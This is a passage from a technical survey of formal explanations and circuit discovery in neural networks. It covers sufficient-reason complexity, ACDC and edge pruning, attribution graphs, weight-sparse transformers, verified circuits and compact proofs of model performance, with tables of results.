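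| What happens to the free features | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|
| Fixed replacement values | NP-complete |
| Any values in a bounded neighborhood | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Random values, with a required probability of the same decision | NP^PP-hard |

Allowing exceptions does not make the smallest reason easy to find, because the problem is NP^PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as an NP search in which each candidate requires a difficult probability calculation. With fixed or random values, even getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above zero, where n is the number of features. Keeping all n features already comes within a factor of n, unless the smallest reason is empty, so almost no useful guarantee is possible in the worst case. For a bounded neighborhood, getting within a factor of n^(1/2−ε)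 is hard for the second level of the hierarchy.

### How large a network can be

These results do not rule out finding subset-minimal reasons for particular networks, but each solver call becomes slow as the network grows. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the work by merging units that behave similarly. For each output, the smaller network returns a range that includes the original network's value. If the ranges guarantee a decision, the original network must make it too. If they are too wide to tell, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. This cut the average time to find a minimal reason from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours on a traffic-sign network, and from 208 seconds to 122 seconds on a handwritten-digit network.

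They also checked two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which test a proposed reason on samples instead of proving it sufficient. On each of the three image sets, at most 25% of the reasons from either method were sufficient.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, using a kind of proof that takes less computation. The program calculates a bound on how much each pixel could contribute to a rival class, and frees a group only if the bounds add up to too little to change the decision. Testing each pixel separately would not be enough, because two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but change the decision together, much as two don't-care sets in a circuit may each be safe to use alone but not together. The program then recalculates the bounds assuming that only a limited number of further pixels will change, which tightens them and can allow it to free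 more pixels.

The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues tested was ResNet-2B, which sorts small color photographs into ten classes. It has five convolutional layers, the largest with about 100,000 weights. For comparison, the whole of GPT-2 small has 124 million. As far as they know, nobody had computed proved reasons for such a complex network before. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of their method freed only about five of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes on a large graphics processor. They also report that the complete procedure freed an average of only 241 pixels. The reasons therefore kept about 550 or 780 pixels on average, depending on which figure is used. Smaller reasons may exist because the bounds are not exact.

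These guarantees also cover only very small changes. The red, green and blue values of a free pixel could each vary by at most 2/255 of their range, which a viewer would hardly notice. Noise this faint in the free pixels cannot change the decision, but the guarantees do not cover larger changes, such as painting over those pixels.

### Training a network to give short reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoided the search by training networks to output a reason along with each decision. During training, the network processes each input twice. On the first pass, it produces a decision and a score for every feature, and the high-scoring features form the reason. On the second pass, the training program keeps those features and changes the others. It penalizes wrong decisions, decisions that change on the second pass, and long reasons.

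This works on much larger networks, but it does not prove that the reasons are sufficient. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to output reasons that averaged 0.46% of the image and took less than a millisecond to produce. For 81% of the test images, a search found no small change to the rest of the image that altered the decision. Anchors took about two minutes per image and produced reasons covering 20% of it, which passed the same test 89% of the time. The training reduced ResNet50's accuracy by 4.7%. With the language model BERT, the reasons for judging a film review positive or negative averaged 29% of the text, and replacing all the other words with a mask symbol left 98% of the decisions unchanged.

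A failed attack does not show that every attack would fail. On handwritten digits, Anchors' reasons withstood 97.5% of these attacks, but only 25% of the reasons were sufficient in the other study's tests. The two studies used different networks and different limits on the changes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat resistance to attack as a substitute for proof.

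### Which reason to show, and in what terms

If a decision has 30 minimal reasons, a user who sees one may take it for the only one. Darwiche addresses this with the complete reason, a single formula that combines all the minimal reasons. With a suitable representation of the classifier, a program can compute this formula in time proportional to the size of that representation, but the formula may be too complicated for people to read.

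Another answer is to let the user decide which features to drop first. For digit images, Ignatiev and colleagues' program originally tried to drop pixels starting from the top left, so the reasons consisted mostly of pixels near the bottom. When it started with pixels far from the center, the reasons were easier to interpret. Both sets of reasons were correct, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the network relies on the center of the image, even though the order of deletion had favored those pixels.

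Features can also be too specific. Darwiche describes a decision tree that returns "yes" for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. A reason restricted to the intervals containing those values is "age at least 40 and index from 27 up to 30". A more general reason is "age at least 18 and index at least 27, or age at least 40 and index at least 25". The general reason also shows how far the person's age or weight could change without affecting the decision.

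In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers' decisions with concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels, which they say often have no meaning on their own. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to find a direction in the classifier's activations for each concept, and then erase one or more concepts at a time. A reason is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the decision when the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that the classifier relied on the surroundings.

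Canizales and colleagues applied this method to CLIP itself and to two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19. Fully checking that a set of concepts is sufficient would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts. They avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original decision. They give experimental evidence for the assumption, but if it fails, a supposed reason may not be sufficient. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) instead guarantees sufficient and minimal concepts if the layer it explains is linear and the outputs of the layer before it are bounded. A single unit in that layer may still represent several concepts, so even a proved reason can be hard to put into words.

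## The search for small circuits inside neural networks, 2022 to 2026

A sufficient reason identifies the inputs that determined a decision, but not the steps the network took to use them. To find those steps, researchers look for a neural circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for a small piece of English grammar in GPT-2 small.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, replacing one attention head's activations at a time with those from a sentence about three unrelated people and noting which replacements made the answer worse. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads this way. Some of these heads detect that a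 name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The 26 heads are not the whole mechanism, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place throughout and the model fails at the task without them.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and averaged the result over many sentences. Call this average F. For the full model M, it is 3.56. They then set three conditions for a neural circuit C:

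- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so C does about as well as M.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of C, so C and M still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there is a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v matters at least once certain other parts are gone.

The second condition, completeness, is needed because networks can contain backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, by replacing their activations with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. A logic minimizer would delete these backups, since the function is the same without them. Completeness requires the researcher to list them, because the aim is to describe the network rather than shrink it.

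The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's score. A smaller neural circuit, without the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, came closer to the full score, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone despite being less complete. All 26 heads passed the test of minimality, though some changed the score by little more than 1%. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Tests on random subsets found no problem, but a greedy search found sets K for which the neural circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original score.

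Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training program, showed that a neural circuit can pass all three tests and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes. Their toy model adds the outputs of three parts. Part A does the task alone, and the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel out.

| Neural circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
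| A, −1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The full set counts as minimal because removing either constant alone changes the sum, much as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues. The second row is odder because removing something from that neural circuit makes it "complete". Whether a set is minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If −1 and +1 count as a single part, removing that part changes nothing, so the full set is no longer minimal.

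### From deleting edges to adjusting all of them at once

Wang and colleagues did much of their search by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the deletion step with a program called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry activations from one part to another, and works from the output back to the input:

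1. It overwrites the activation on one edge with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, averaged over a set of sample prompts. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge for good.
4. It moves on to the next edge.

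One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's procedure resembles the one that deletes redundant terms from a cover one at a time, and an unlucky order can likewise lead to a worse result. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect the outcome in one of their experiments. But the two procedures differ in three ways. First, a minimizer deletes a term only if every input that needs a 1 still gets it, so deletions do no harm, however many there are. ACDC tolerates a small loss at each deletion, and its rule doesn't prevent thousands of these losses from adding up. Second, one pass is enough to make a cover irredundant, but one pass of ACDC on the toy model above would keep both −1 and +1, although the pair is useless. Third,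 ACDC has no counterpart to Espresso's EXPAND, because it can't change the parts that training produced.

ACDC is also slow, because it tests every edge separately. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the slope of the score to estimate the importance of all edges at once, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. The estimate ignores how removing one edge changes the importance of another. If two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough, both can look unimportant and the method may drop both, as a synthesis program might with two incompatible don't-care sets. ACDC would delete the first edge but keep the second, because removing both would change the score.

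In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues gave each edge an adjustable setting between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activation with the corrupted one. Training adjusts all the settings together, with a penalty for edges that stay on, then rounds each to 0 or 1. An edge that is nearly off can come back if the loss of another edge makes it useful. ACDC cannot reverse its choices this way, and Espresso needs its REDUCE step to do so. On GPT-2 small, the method found neural circuits with less than half the edges that earlier methods needed for the same faithfulness.

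Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to Code Llama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". A circuit with about 1,500 of the model's 3.88 million edges (0.04%) matched the full model's performance, but the researchers could explain only parts of the circuit.

None of these programs computes a lower bound on circuit size. Bhaskar and colleagues halved the number of edges, which proved that the earlier circuits were at least twice as large as necessary by that measure of faithfulness, but nobody knows how much smaller the new circuits could be.

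### Which searches are provably hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is, in the worst case, to find circuits inside neural networks. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers, and distinguished circuits that must work on given inputs from those that must work on every possible input.

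| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons to patch so that the output becomes a chosen one | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient neural circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
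| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |
| A sufficient neural circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Polynomial time | Open |

The first row resembles logic minimization, where finding the shortest equivalent formula is also a second-level problem. Shallow networks are no easier. For the first four rows, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest answer, or within any percentage the user asks for. The results for given inputs are useful in practice because a program can translate an NP-complete problem into a formula for a SAT solver, though the solver may not finish.

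The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal neural circuit. One can be found quickly by removing neurons from the whole network one at a time, in any order. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one usually does not, so some removal must be the first to make the output wrong. The neurons present just before that removal form a sufficient neural circuit. The neuron removed next is indispensable to that circuit, but all the others may be superfluous.

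A researcher therefore gets a place to intervene but not a short description. Removing that neuron also won't necessarily change what the full network does, since a backup may take over. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding neural circuits of this kind but unlikely to find truly minimal ones, which would explain why its results often contain parts that do nothing.

These theorems concern worst-case networks, and trained ones may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues concede this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Espresso did well on real chips despite similar theorems, but Rudell could check its results against exact minimums, which interpretability researchers don't have for language models.

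### Many neural circuits, and many ways to score one

The not-all-equal function has 18 covers made of prime implicants, of which five are irredundant and two are minimum. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made a similar count for a neural network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, tested every possible neural circuit, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. For each of these neural circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons.

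The 85 neural circuits are comparable to the 18 covers, not the two minimum ones, because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any with parts they did not need. Keeping only the smallest would shorten the list, but they report that this did not leave a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so language models may also have fewer explanations, since they must use the same parts for many tasks. But in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid neural circuits.

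One response is that an explanation need only be useful, a position that Méloux and colleagues take seriously. It is reasonable if all the candidate explanations predict the same behavior, but it fails if they differ on untested inputs, as the two formulas for Stokke's fishing disputes did.

The score also depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their neural circuits in the same way. When they retested Wang and colleagues' heads, replacing activations on edges instead of whole heads raised the typical score from 87% to well over 100%. The choice of replacement values also affected the score.

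A neural circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 86%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures with the second. Miller and colleagues also found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the good average partly reflects errors that cancel. They advise researchers to report the worst case as well.

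Scores this erratic are not unusual. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for neural circuits that read ambiguous sentences, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding more parts to a circuit moved its score toward 1, but not steadily, whereas in logic minimization, adding an implicant to a cover can never make the output wrong.

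### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a list of them explains little about a large model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, therefore used smaller units called features. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, a program draws an attribution graph showing how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word.

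In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups give an example from a small Google model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". A graph of the computation also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

These graphs account for only part of a model's behavior. In an 18-layer test model, the version with substituted layers chose the same next word as the original half the time. The test used only words that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the substitute got wrong as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original. The output then matches exactly, but only because the graph includes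 the unexplained remainder, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behavior explained, and can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Better evidence comes from changing a feature and checking whether the model responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that it generally did, with some exceptions. But each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program. They also report that error nodes often interrupt the paths they are trying to trace.

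The substitute may also reach the right answer through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known method. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. In hardware terms, it flattened a multilevel network into two levels. Flattening is harmless when only the function matters, but here the researcher wanted to know about the levels. In the Dallas example, the same fault could show a shortcut that the model never used.

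In another 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether the substitute is necessary. They found that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, an earlier way of extracting features. They trace neural circuits directly through the neurons, which removes one source of error.

### Training a model to have small neural circuits

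When designers cannot simplify a circuit, they can sometimes start from a better one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied this idea at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

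The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks in Python code and pruned each model until its average loss reached 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Deleting these nodes from the full model ruined its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

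A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Editing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's answer. They describe this result as preliminary.

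In February 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported a replication on short English stories. The sparse models again had smaller neural circuits in most cases, but the pruning method had serious faults. One test pruned the model for the nonsensical task of predicting "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, even though it only removes parts and nobody had trained the model to do the task.

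Another test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. The pruning examples always paired a boy with a girl, so same-gender pairs were in effect don't-cares, and a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model did not rely on that rule, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those kept only the wrong rule.

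The replication attributes the problems it found to the pruning rather than the sparse training, and later work gives sparse training some support. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of searching for a neural circuit. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. This approach avoids judging a part by one task, but it does not yet explain how thousands of such weights work together.

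### How much error a safety decision can tolerate

Gao and colleagues suggest that a sparse model bridged to a frontier model and trained only on a subject such as deception could help developers argue that the larger model is safe. How accurate the sparse model's explanation must be depends on what developers want to conclude from it.

Researchers can test whether a signal influences a model's refusals by changing the signal and seeing whether the refusals change. An explanation that covers half of the behavior may be enough for this purpose, because the unexplained half does not invalidate the result.

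It is much harder to show that a model has no other way of doing something. GPT-2 small barely got worse at its task when Wang and colleagues knocked out the attention heads that contributed most to it. A developer who disabled the known neural circuit for a dangerous behavior could likewise find the behavior almost intact. For ruling this out, 87% faithfulness is of little use, and 99% might not be much better, since a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 prompts could fall entirely within the remaining 1%.

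Testing an explanation on more prompts lowers the bound on its error rate only slowly. If it agrees with the model on all 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Over a billion prompts, that is 300,000 disagreements. The estimate also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely when a user is trying to make the model misbehave. Where a single failure could do great harm, a developer needs a limit on the worst error, like the one some designers of approximate circuits set. None of the searches described here provides such a limit.

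Developers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts failures that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues predicted that mentioning the right name twice would make the model err more often. Its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%, though they admit that someone could have guessed this without the neural circuit. Gao and colleagues made a less obvious prediction. Their model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Their model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

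## Proving that a neural circuit matches its network

Testing a neural circuit on samples doesn't show how far its output can differ from the network's on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove a limit on this difference by joining the circuit to the network, much as engineers join two logic circuits in a miter. Their proofs cover every input in a small region, but so far only for vision models divided into at most 72 parts.

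### Two copies with one input

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of allowed inputs and a description of a bad output. It tries to prove that no allowed input produces the bad output, or to find one that does. To compare two networks, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the neural circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and treat the pair as one network. They call this a siamese encoding. In the copy, every activation outside the neural circuit stays fixed, at zero in the main experiments. The verifier then tries to prove that

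|f_G(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of a given image,

where f_G is the full network's score for the correct class and f_C is the neural circuit's. "Within ε" means that no pixel differs by more than ε. A miter has no counterpart to the tolerance δ, because logic circuits either agree or they don't.

The search itself is greedy, like ACDC's, but it removes a part only if the verifier proves that the scores stay within the tolerance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with an ordinary test on the images in place of the proof. Each neural circuit had to work for three images at once. The table gives averages, and "held" is the share of neural circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighborhoods of their three images:

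| Data set | Parts in network | Tested: time | Tested: size | Tested: held | Proven: time | Proven: size | Proven: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
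| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

The proofs added one to three parts on average but took thousands of times as long as testing. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to testing, since the tested version used only the three original images. A version that also used altered images would probably have held more often.

The neighborhoods are very small, with ε set to 0.01 for MNIST. When Hadad and colleagues raised it to 0.05, the proven neural circuits grew to 28.75 of the network's 31 parts, so pruning removed almost nothing. None of the circuits that had only been tested matched the network throughout the larger neighborhood.

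A circuit's size also depends on what counts as a match. The main experiments limited only the change in the correct class's score, which does not guarantee that the neural circuit picks the same class as the network. Proven MNIST circuits had 12.0 parts when the correct class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when all ten scores had to stay within 4.0 of the originals.

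Fixing the outside activations at zero is an arbitrary choice, so a second encoding lets them vary. The full network processes any image in the neighborhood, and the neural circuit processes the original image with the outside activations taken from that run. On MNIST, neural circuits found by setting outside activations to zero matched the network in 58.0% of cases, and those found by setting them to averages matched it in 55.7%. The proven neural circuits always matched and were smaller, with 17.0 parts compared with 20.0 for the zero method and 19.2 for the average method. On CIFAR-10, the proven neural circuits kept 65.6 of 72 parts. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, and the reported percentages exclude these.

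### Four grades of minimality

A proof that a neural circuit matches its network does not show that the neural circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network, which takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines six parts with exclusive-or:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂.

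| Grade | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching neural circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal set is v₁ to v₅, but that set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.

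Stricter grades of minimality take more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal neural circuit in a number of checks proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, or about five for a network with 31 parts. Repeated passes that continue until every remaining part is indispensable find a locally minimal circuit, but could take up to 496 checks for the same network.

For covers of a logic function, local and subset minimality are equivalent, because adding an implicant to a correct cover never makes it wrong. Hadad and colleagues call the corresponding property of neural circuits monotonicity, meaning that a neural circuit that matches the network still matches when parts are added. If this property holds, one greedy pass produces a subset-minimal neural circuit. Suppose the pass ended with C, and a smaller matching neural circuit C′ lay inside it. Then some part of C is not in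 C′. When the pass tested that part, all of C′ was still present, so by monotonicity the neural circuit would still have matched without the part. The pass would then have removed it, which contradicts its being in C.

The toy network is not monotonic, because the circuit with v₁ alone matches the network but the circuit with both v₁ and v₂ does not. To get monotonicity in a real network, the researchers let both the input and the borrowed activations vary, and draw the borrowed activations from at least the region that the input covers. Adding a part to the circuit then replaces a value that could have come from anywhere in that region with the value from the current input, a case the proof already covers.

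Their theorem also requires the activations to be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some parts take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input must exist that produces the whole combination. This condition is hard to meet in a network with several layers, because the activations of one layer determine those of the next, so values taken from two different images will usually conflict. The guarantee of subset-minimality therefore depends on a condition that trained networks are unlikely to satisfy exactly.

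### A lower bound on size

Hadad and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which the heuristic searches lack, from blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal from the full network breaks the match. If monotonicity holds, every matching neural circuit contains at least one part from every blocking set. A matching circuit with no part from some blocking set would fit inside the network that remains after that set is removed. That network doesn't match, so adding parts to the circuit would have broken the match, which monotonicity rules out. The smallest set of parts that includes a member of every blocking set is therefore a cardinally minimal neural circuit. Ignatiev and colleagues used the same relation to find the smallest reasons for a classifier's decisions.

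A program can find the minimum without finding all the blocking sets. The smallest set that hits every blocking set it has found gives a lower bound on the size of the true minimum. If that smallest set also passes the verifier, it is the minimum.

The researchers tried this on 50 MNIST images, one at a time, looking for blocking sets of up to three parts. For 31 parts, there are 4,991 such groups to check. No neural circuit from the greedy search was smaller than the bound, and some met it exactly. This is the closest this line of work has come to Rudell's comparison of Espresso with exact minimums, though the bound is valid only if monotonicity holds. In the toy network, where it doesn't hold, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the match. Each is therefore a blocking set by itself, which gives a lower bound of five parts even though v₁ alone is enough.

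The number of groups also grows quickly. GPT-2 small, divided into 32,000 edges as in earlier searches, has about 5.5 trillion groups of three.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

These proofs treat the network as a set of equations and don't use researchers' understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove how accurate it is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all.

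The explanation of these models is simple. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Each proof uses more of this explanation than the one above it:

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
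| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also let one worst case stand for all sufficiently small numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also replace two large matrices with cheap approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second method relies on attention averaging its inputs. If the model is right on every simpler input made from the same numbers, with the same maximum and the same last number, it is also right on the original. The third method relies on attention rising steadily with a number's size, so numbers far below the maximum can be handled together. The approximations in the last row save almost nothing on a model this small, but Gross and colleagues designed them to scale better.

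The models' real accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The proven accuracy falls because the proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to patching, except that the unexplained parts take whatever values do the most damage, instead of averages or values from another prompt. Errors that happen to cancel can make a neural circuit look good, but they would not raise its proven accuracy.

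The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, models that fitted the approximation more closely got higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for mechanistic explanations from any source, since a good explanation should yield a high bound from a short proof. Wu, Jaburi, Gross and colleagues have since applied the method to networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups.

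The main obstacle is bounding how small errors combine. Attention multiplies several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. The errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody has a short argument for why. This problem arose in a model with only one layer, whereas GPT-2 small has twelve layers.

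### How large a network a verifier can handle

Leading verifiers compute upper and lower limits on every unit's value, layer by layer. When the final limits are too loose to settle the question, they split it into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and repeat the calculation for each. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier Hadad and colleagues had used, won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two people created with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

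Verifiers are further from handling language models than the size of the largest network in the competition suggests. That network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small, but the competition had only 18 problems about it, and the easiest let a single pixel vary. Transformers, the family that includes language models, are much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. GPT-2 small is more than 1,600 times larger than either.

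Verification can be difficult for reasons besides size. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each on six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. It failed on 14% of the problems for one of the six.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) made proofs about language models one layer at a time. They compared layers of GPT-2 and a few larger models, including the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 1B, with the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to extract features. As in a miter, the layer and its substitute receive the same input, and the verifier proves a bound on the difference between their outputs. The allowed inputs came from replacing words with synonyms.

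In GPT-2, the proven limit on the difference grew toward the later layers. The verifier's looseness does not fully explain this, because the differences that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs grew too. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest when synonyms replaced the original words. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

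Proofs for single layers cover a whole model only if everything one layer can output lies inside the region assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff estimated each region from sample sentences, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the estimated region was about five times too small.

### Why the same check is easier for hardware

Much of the ability of chip equivalence checkers to handle large circuits comes from merging internal signals that the two circuits share. Because a neural circuit is also made from its network, the same method works for parts that read the input directly. But once patching changes an activation, every later part that depends on it receives a different value from its counterpart in the full network. A checker cannot merge these signals, even if their values are close. It has to carry the difference forward, and the bounds on that difference tend to widen at each layer.

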